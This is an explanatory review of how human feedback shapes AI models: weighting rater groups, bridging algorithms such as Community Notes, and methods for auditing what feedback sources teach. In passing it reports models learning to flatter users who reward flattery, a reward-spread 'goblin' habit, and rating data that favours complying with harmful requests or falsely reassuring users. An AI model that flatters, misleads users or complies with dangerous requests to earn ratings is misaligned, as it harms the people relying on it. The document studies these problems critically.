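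They then trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The method improved results for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, the two worst served were Egypt and Japan, which had some of the largest datasets. Weighting by size would then have given them less help. But each prompt named the country, so the model could answer differently for each one, and the test doesn't show what happens when one answer has to suit everyone.

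A high prediction error can also mean that a group's choices are hard to predict. Even a perfect model has an average error of 0.33 on people who pick their favourite answer 90% of the time, and 0.67 on people who do so 60% of the time. The method would keep giving more weight to the second group, even if its members were just careless. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on the group with the highest error can lower average performance, and offer a setting that balances that group's performance against the average.

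Realistic tests are still rare. For example, *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) uses 60 simulated raters, in three equal groups programmed to prefer short, detailed or technical answers, whereas real groups are rarely so equal in size or so distinct in their preferences.

### Predicting each person's judgement

A developer can avoid treating groups as uniform by modelling each rater separately. In Gordon, Patel and colleagues' *Jury Learning* (2022), a model learns to predict how every annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment for toxicity. A moderator then decides who should sit on a jury, for instance six men and six women with equal numbers from four ethnic groups. The system repeatedly draws annotators who fit the description and predicts their ratings. Its verdict is

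$$\hat y(x) = \operatorname*{median}_{t}\left(\frac{1}{|J_t|}\sum_{j \in J_t} f(x,j)\right)$$

where $J_t$ is the jury in draw $t$, and $f(x,j)$ is the predicted rating of comment $x$ by juror $j$. The moderator can see how the predicted votes split and find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries for this system. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the dataset would have supplied by default. Using these juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The model's predictions for individual jurors were off by an average of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that makes the same prediction for everyone.

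These results show that the choice of jury matters, but not that the communities preferred the new verdicts. In jury learning, a moderator chooses the jurors, who never see the new comment, yet Coyne regards the method as an example of annotators having authority. If a dataset has only a handful of non-binary annotators, giving them many seats means relying repeatedly on predictions about the same few people.

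Language models can use individual records in a similar way. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Lipton and Leqi, 2024) replaces the shared score $r(x,y)$ with $r(x,y,u)$, where $u$ is the user. Training produces a list of numbers that summarises each person's tastes, and a generic list for people with no data. On a dataset of text summaries, the personalised version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, matched individual preferences better than the ordinary version.

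Someone who has never left feedback gets the generic list, which the model learned from people who have. Personalisation therefore works best for users who have already left feedback. This fits Orlikowski and colleagues' finding that demographic details barely help to predict a stranger's ratings. Williams and colleagues found that personalisation can also teach a model to flatter the users who reward flattery.

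### Keeping disagreement in the reward

Another approach is to tell the reward model how divided people are. Padmakumar and colleagues asked Llama 3 to judge every pair of answers in their training data ten times, with some randomness so that its choices would vary. If $k$ of the $n$ judgements favour the first answer, the margin is

$$m = \frac{|k - n/2|}{n/2}$$

A 5–5 split gives a margin of 0, a 9–1 split gives 0.8, and a unanimous vote gives 1. Training then minimises

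$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

The reward model has to put a larger gap between two answers when the judgements agree than when they are split.

On the same 150 test pairs, the margin raised the reward model's correlation with people's estimates from 0.57 to 0.63 for prompts with several good answers, but made almost no difference for prompts with one correct answer. Results for individual datasets were less consistent. The correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.66 on 25 pairs from PRISM and fell from 0.68 to 0.64 on 25 pairs from WebGPT, a dataset of answers to general questions.

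The method is cheap because nobody has to rate the training data again. But its ten answers come from one model rather than ten people, so if Llama 3 always picks the same side of a question that divides people, the answers will show a consensus that doesn't exist. The margin also doesn't show who disagrees. The last stage of training can turn a modest lead for one answer into near-certainty, so a developer who wants varied answers also needs a method such as the split penalty that Slocum and colleagues tested in 2025.

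### Community Notes and agreement across sides

On the social network X, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. At first, X displayed a note when at least 84% of its raters found it helpful. Raters tended to approve notes from their own political side and reject those from the other. In February 2022 X switched to an algorithm that looks for agreement between people who usually disagree, a method called bridging.

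The simplest bridging rule, which *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes, ranks each statement by its approval rate in the group that likes it least. X's algorithm doesn't need anyone to name the groups. As Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gaming Consensus*, it predicts the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

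A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The average rating is $\mu$, and $i_u$ measures how generous the user is. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the positions of the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints that the algorithm infers from past ratings. The note's appeal after accounting for viewpoint is $i_n$. X displays the note if $i_n$ is high enough, typically at least 0.40. The algorithm also penalises large values, so a note needs a fair amount of support to reach the threshold.

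Suppose 80 raters with a viewpoint of +1 and 20 with a viewpoint of −1 rate two notes. All 80 find the first note helpful and all 20 reject it. On each side, 75% find the second note helpful. Assume equally generous raters, no penalty and an average rating of 0.3.

| | Overall approval | $f_n$ | $i_n$ | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 80% | 0.5 | 0.2 | No |
| Second note | 75% | 0 | 0.45 | Yes |

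The first note's support fits its viewpoint, so the algorithm attributes much of it to $f_n$. The sizes of the two sides make no difference in this example.

But bridging does not represent everyone who reads the posts. As introduced in *Birdwatch* (2022), under the programme's original name, the algorithm counts only people who have rated at least ten notes. The paper's first dataset had 3,261 such raters, who averaged 38 ratings each. X's algorithm also removes raters who diverge too much from the consensus. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X still uses a single scale of viewpoints to avoid fitting the data too closely. Two camps of politically active volunteers could agree on a note that occasional readers find confusing, and the algorithm would count this as broad support.

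*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after the switch. Contributors' inferred viewpoints became less sharply divided into two camps. A measure of how cleanly their interactions split into opposing sides fell from 0.74 to 0.65. But the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%. This may be because volunteers must build up a rating record before they can write notes, and it is easier to reject a note for an obvious flaw than to check its sources.

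The algorithm may not have caused the change, since X was also recruiting new contributors, though the pattern also held among people who were active in both periods. Ten independent evaluators judged 80 notes from each period. The average helpfulness score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.155$), so it is uncertain whether the notes got better.

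Requiring broad agreement also keeps most notes from ever appearing. Selvam and colleagues report that volunteers had written 1.85 million notes by January 2025, of which 7.9% had helpful status and 88.1% still needed more ratings. Bertani and colleagues cite evidence that notes appear an average of 26 hours after the post, while half of a post's reposts happen within about six hours.

X can leave a post without a note, but a chatbot usually has to reply. In the example of 1,000 users, 30% of the group that likes answer A less supports it, and the equivalent figure for answer B is 20%, so neither appeals to both groups. The developer would have to find a third answer that both groups like, or accept that one group will be unhappy.

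### Personal data, groups and strategic answers

Weighting by activity requires little new information, because a company's logs already record how often each account leaves feedback. Weighting by age, religion or ethnicity requires asking people or guessing, and European data protection law restricts the use of data about religion and ethnicity. Religion also had the largest gaps in agreement among the reward models that Li, Fang and colleagues tested. Even ordinary details can identify someone when they are combined.

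Grouping people by their choices, as Chakraborty and colleagues do, avoids these questions, but the developer has to decide how many groups to look for. A group that emerges from the data may not match any population whose size is known, and people who left no feedback aren't in any group.

The choice of groups can decide the result. Weights based on activity won't correct an imbalance between old and young users. Weighting by more traits soon leaves too few ratings in each group. With five age bands and ten countries, the 475 ratings from light users would average fewer than ten per combination of age and country. Max-min methods are even more sensitive to this choice, because they protect a group of 50 as much as a group of 950. If every user were a separate group, these methods would optimize the model for whoever was hardest to please.

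Any weighting rule also rewards people who learn how it works. A heavy user who spread 40 ratings over 40 new accounts would look like 40 light users, and each rating could count about 80 times as much. People could also misstate their age or country to make their ratings count more. Bridging makes it harder for a group to win by numbers alone. But Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes, found that coordinated accounts could sometimes create a false appearance of broad agreement, and X has added defences. Identity checks make such manipulation harder but require even more personal data.

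### Which methods are in use?

| Method | Main test | Use in a product |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing heavy users' influence | Facebook's News Feed | Approved in a much weaker form in 2017 |
| Bridging | Millions of ratings on X | X and Meta use it to choose notes |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Simulated users; models of up to 7 billion parameters | None reported |
| Group-robust optimisation | Artificial data; survey answers from five countries | None reported |
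| Jury learning | A toxicity dataset and 18 moderators | None reported |
| Personalised RLHF | A dataset of text summaries | None reported |
| Disagreement margin | 150 pairs of answers | None reported |

TikTok and Google have also adopted notes systems based on bridging, but Selvam and colleagues know of no published algorithm for either. All these systems choose which notes to display rather than train a chatbot, so their success is only indirect evidence of how bridging would affect a language model.

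Companies may already reweight the feedback that trains their chatbots, but outsiders can't tell because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish how much of it comes from each group. The once-a-day measure of engagement in *CharacterFlywheel* is a partial exception, but the developers used it only to judge which updates were successful, not to weight the ratings used in training.

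## How can an auditor find out what a feedback source is teaching a model?

Giving a group's feedback more weight can backfire if nobody knows what that feedback rewards. An auditor may work for the developer or for an outside body, and how much they can find out depends on their access. Some methods require the feedback records, others require the ability to retrain the model, and a few require only the finished product.

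### Finding the reasons behind annotators' choices

A reward model can predict which answer annotators will choose, but it doesn't show why. An auditor could test whether annotators prefer longer or more flattering answers, but would miss any preference nobody had thought of. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that looks for the differences between answers that matter to annotators, without starting from a list of possible preferences.

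Software turns each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content, and subtracts one list from the other to capture how the answers differ. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active features, summarises these differences with 32 features, of which only about four are active for a typical pair. One feature might be active when one answer has more emojis than the other.

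Next, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes the difference in words. Another model applies that description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the results correlate with the feature's actual values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed.

The last step tests whether a feature helps to predict the annotators' choices:

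$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $z$ is how much more strongly answer A shows the feature than answer B, $\ell$ is the difference in their lengths, and $\alpha$ is a constant. A positive $\beta$ means annotators tend to choose answers with the feature even when length is the same. The researchers convert $\beta$ into a change in an answer's chance of being chosen. In their illustration, emojis raise that chance by 15 percentage points.

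They applied the method to seven datasets, including Chatbot Arena, PRISM, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and Community Alignment, which was designed to cover a wide range of values. The table lists some of the preferences they found.

| Dataset | Feature of an answer | Change in chance of winning, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
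| Anthropic | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Anthropic | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |

The features seem to capture real preferences. When used to predict annotators' choices, they achieved about two thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing. In Community Alignment, where some annotators explained their choices in writing, 60% of the explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for inactive features chosen at random. But the researchers had removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, so an auditor can't use the method to find out whether annotators reward false answers.

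Some sources teach opposite preferences. Flippant jokes help an answer on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in Anthropic's data. Developers often mix such datasets, and the preferences may then cancel out or influence the model in ways nobody intended.

The answers in a dataset also limit what a model can learn from it. PRISM and Community Alignment gave participants the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style and in whether they engaged with the topic. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values, so its answers differed more in what they recommended. An auditor can find this limit before anyone pays for judgements, because the first two steps don't use the annotators' choices.

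Chatbot Arena volunteers' dislike of refusals looked dangerous. The researchers read the pairs of answers in which this feature was strongest and found that one model had correctly refused a harmful request, the other had often complied, and volunteers overwhelmingly preferred the answer that complied. The researchers then reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 strongest examples and trained a small reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2% on a safety test where guessing would score 25%, and hardly changed on other skills, such as mathematics.

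Reversing the choices also changed Chatbot Arena's ranking. Of 30 models, 16 gained or lost at least 50 points on the leaderboard's scale, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112. But the researchers replaced the volunteers' judgement with their own, and an auditor who does this should disclose it. Deleting the examples would have been milder, because it would not have taught the model the opposite preference.

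If the data records who made each choice, the method can also show where people disagree. Community Alignment's annotators generally preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

### Turning choices into written principles

Other methods ask a language model to propose the reasons directly. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) show a model one pair of answers at a time, tell it which answer won, and ask for principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A model then applies each remaining principle to the data, and the method keeps the principles with the highest number of matches minus mismatches.

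The researchers checked the resulting list by giving it to a language model and measuring how often the model reproduced the annotators' choices. In the hardest test, they reversed the choices in a public dataset, so that the usually worse answer was marked as better. A model matched the reversed choices 34% of the time without the list and 61% of the time with it. The list had therefore captured preferences that the model would not have followed by default.

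They also used the method to look for reasons for the regional differences in PRISM's rankings. The principles for the group that favoured a small Mistral model suggested that its members liked the model's concise answers. The principles for a group from another region, which disliked a small Llama model, often included a preference for more detail. These explanations came from only 30 and 80 pairs, and the researchers tested them on the same pairs, so they are hypotheses to check on new data.

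Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking ten features or principles per dataset from each. They found that 43 of their own 50 features helped to predict choices, compared with 28 of the 50 written principles. The principles also missed Chatbot Arena volunteers' preference for unsafe answers. But when the researchers combined both sets on a safety dataset, eight principles still helped and only four features did. An auditor could reasonably use both, since the principles tend to be broader and the features more specific.

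A fixed list of traits makes it easier to compare sources. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, have a language model decide which answer in each pair is, say, more confident or more polite. They then measure how closely these labels match people's choices:

$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance}$$

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the answers differ on the trait, and $\kappa$ (Cohen's kappa) measures agreement beyond chance between the trait and people's choices. If one answer is more confident in 60% of pairs, and people choose it in 70% of those, $\kappa$ is (0.7 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.4 and the strength is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A negative strength means people tend to avoid the trait.

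The most useful comparison comes from MultiPref, a dataset in which experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged the same 10,000 pairs of answers. All three favoured longer answers, with a strength of 0.30 to 0.32 for experts, 0.37 for non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. Their preference for structured formatting followed the same order. Replacing non-experts with experts would slightly weaken the preference for length, while replacing people with GPT-4 Turbo would strengthen it.

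### Removing a source and retraining

A preference in the data may have little effect on the finished model, because other data can outweigh it. The most direct test of a source's effect is to train the model twice, with and without the source's feedback, and compare the results. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026) describes this leave-one-out test as the most faithful way to measure what a single record contributes, and the same reasoning applies to all the feedback from a vendor, a country or a group of heavy users.

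Large developers rarely publish such tests, but researchers have compared public sources by adding them one at a time. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained the same models on five preference datasets, keeping all other settings fixed. Training a Llama model on a dataset of programming preferences raised its score on a coding test from 57.9% to 70.7%, but lowered its score on a science test from 55.0% to 45.1%. A Qwen model trained on the same data improved at coding without the loss in science. The effect of a source depends on the model trained on it, so an audit of one model may not apply to another.

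Retraining a large model for every source would be expensive, so developers can run the comparison on smaller models first. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this approach for data used in an earlier stage of training. Each test run took half of its data from the new source and half from the existing mixture. However, a larger model may react differently.

Removing one source at a time can also hide what overlapping sources teach. Suppose a model scores 50 on a test before preference training, 60 after training on either vendor A's or vendor B's data alone, and 62 after training on both. Removing either vendor's data lowers the score by only 2 points, although together they raised it by 12. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages a source's contribution over every order in which the sources could be added. Each vendor's data adds 10 points if it comes first and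 2 if it comes second, so each has a Shapley value of 6.

An exact calculation of each source's contribution normally needs a separate training run for every combination of sources. That means $2^n - 1$ runs for $n$ sources, or 511 runs for nine. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) reduces the 511 runs to nine. It proves that, for direct preference optimisation and related methods, each source changes the relative probability of two answers by a fixed factor if training is perfect and handles one source after another. The auditor can therefore train one model per source and multiply these factors to predict the effect of any combination. The predictions are approximate because real training is imperfect.

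A source's value also depends on the test used to measure it. Vendor A's data might raise a friendliness score and lower an accuracy score, and an auditor can't use the calculation to decide which score should count more.

### Estimating one annotator's influence

A project may have thousands of annotators, too many to retrain the model without each one. Influence functions estimate the effect of a judgement from a model that has already been trained. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied them to reward models, using

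$$I(d) = -\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(d)$$

Here $\ell(d)$ is the reward model's error on judgement $d$, and $L_{\text{val}}$ is its error on a small set of trusted judgements. $\nabla$ gives the direction of change to the model that would raise an error fastest, and $H$ describes how the training error curves around the model's current settings. A positive result means giving $d$ more weight would make the model worse on the trusted judgements.

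For 100,000 comparisons, preparing the data took 11.1 hours and the influence calculation then took 92 seconds. An earlier method took 28.8 hours.

Min and colleagues used the method to find judgements in Anthropic's helpfulness data that favoured length over quality. As trusted examples, they chose pairs in which the better answer was short. People then checked the 100 judgements that the method rated most harmful and considered 47 wrong, 38 right and 15 ties. Of 100 judgements chosen at random, they considered 13 wrong. The method is therefore a good way to decide what to review, but deleting everything it flagged would also have removed the 38 judgements that the reviewers considered right.

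The result depends heavily on the trusted examples. As few as 50 were enough to detect a bias towards length that researchers had planted in the data. But when the examples came from a different dataset, the detection score fell from 0.80 to 0.62, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. If doctors supply the trusted examples, the method finds annotators who disagree with doctors, and it might flag different annotators if patients supplied the examples instead.

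To estimate one annotator's influence, an auditor could add up the figures for all their judgements. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, show why the sum can mislead. For $k$ nearly identical judgements, their estimate of the effect of removal has the form

$$ak + bk^2$$

The plain sum includes only $ak$. If $a$ is −1 and $b$ is 0.01, removing 50 such judgements would reduce the error by 25 units, while the plain sum predicts a reduction of 50. In six tests, the corrected estimates were closer to the results of actual retraining, but these tests used small models and no human feedback. A company should check such an estimate by retraining without the annotator's work before it dismisses that person.

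Publishing the scores could also reveal private information about a person's record, because the scores measure how much a model depends on that record.

### How OpenAI traced its goblins

Sometimes an auditor starts with odd behaviour and works backwards to its cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures often. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers.

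OpenAI found that answers written in the optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all answers but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The company then compared answers to the same task with and without the creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creatures higher.

During training, the habit also grew in answers without the Nerdy setting, at almost the same relative rate. OpenAI thinks the reward taught the model the habit, which then spread partly because later training reused the model's own answers as examples. So a reward meant for a small group of users changed the answers everyone received.

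The company removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and that model had the habit too. Mentions of goblins are easy to count, but a slight tendency to reassure people who should see a doctor could spread the same way and be much harder to notice.

### Auditing a product from outside

An outsider without access to the training data can still compare different versions of a product. Findeis and colleagues used Feedback Forensics to compare Meta's public release of Llama 4 Maverick with the version it had entered on Chatbot Arena. The Arena version was wordier and more enthusiastic in nearly every pair of answers. One would expect this from a model chosen to please the site's volunteers, but the comparison can't establish how Meta produced the Arena version.

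To learn whether such differences help people, an auditor needs to compare satisfaction ratings with later outcomes. Suppose a town tests two versions of a chatbot that helps people apply for housing support, and randomly assigns 5,000 people to each. Version A tells people that their form looks ready. Version B asks them to find missing documents first. For each version, 300 people leave a rating straight away. A month later, the town asks a random sample of those who left no rating whether the chatbot helped, and 200 people per version reply.

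| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up among people who left a rating | 85% | 70% |
| Silent users who later said it had helped | 58% | 72% |
| All users who submitted a complete application | 60% | 75% |

A scores 15 points higher than B in the ratings but 15 points lower in the applications. A developer who trained on the ratings would teach the chatbot to tell people that incomplete forms were ready.

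B also does better in the survey. This may be because silent users want different things from people who leave ratings, or because people change their minds once they learn what happened to their application. The town can find out which by asking the people who left ratings the same question. If 60% of them now say that A helped and 73% say that B did, timing explains most of the gap. Reweighting the original ratings would then help little, because the silent users would probably have liked A at first too. If the raters still prefer A, the town should pay more attention to who leaves ratings.

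People who ignore rating buttons may also ignore surveys. If the 200 replies came from 400 invitations, the true figure for A among everyone invited could be anywhere from 29% to 79%, depending on how the others would have answered. The application records avoid this problem because they cover everyone. But if the town counts only submitted forms, a version that made people with complicated cases give up would look successful.

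An outside auditor usually can't assign a company's customers to different versions of its product, but could recruit people and randomly give each of them one of two competing products. For a tool that staff operate, the auditor should follow the patients or claimants as well as the staff.

### What companies disclose and what the law requires

Outsiders can seldom use the more detailed methods on leading chatbots. Djuhera and colleagues note that the companies behind most leading models don't disclose the preference pairs they train on, and that their public summaries are too vague to make up for the missing data.

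The European Union's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to keep documentation that is more detailed than the public summary, including where their training data came from and how they selected it, and to give it to regulators on request. A regulator could therefore ask for details about feedback that are missing from the summary.

The Act sets stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a public benefit. Their developers must manage how they label training data, examine it for bias, and make sure it adequately represents the people the system will be used on. For a benefits system, that means claimants as well as caseworkers. After release, developers must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, but the Act does not specifically require them to survey people who leave no feedback.

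These high-risk rules were originally due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, with December 2027 as the latest start date for uses such as hiring and benefits.

### Do end users share the preference?

An auditor can correctly identify a pattern and still misinterpret it. Annotators for Community Alignment strongly disliked answers that mentioned sustainability, but they seem to have objected to irrelevant mentions of it rather than to environmental concern. 75% of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, and when Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that the answers had brought up sustainability where it wasn't relevant. A reward model could still learn to avoid the subject, even when someone asks how to cut their home's emissions.

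Findeis and colleagues warn that different lists of principles may reproduce the annotators' choices in a dataset equally well, and that none of these lists shows what the annotators were thinking. Asking an annotator the same question again can help show whether their preference is stable, but not whether anyone else shares it.

Experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo all favoured longer answers in MultiPref, but their agreement doesn't show that the extra length helps users, because they were comparing answers, not trying to use them. To find out, a developer could give people short and long answers to their own questions and check what they understood and did next.

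Even if users share a preference, a developer may have good reason not to train on it. A survey might find that most users dislike refusals as much as Chatbot Arena's volunteers do, but it would leave out the people who could be harmed when a chatbot helps someone else with a dangerous request.
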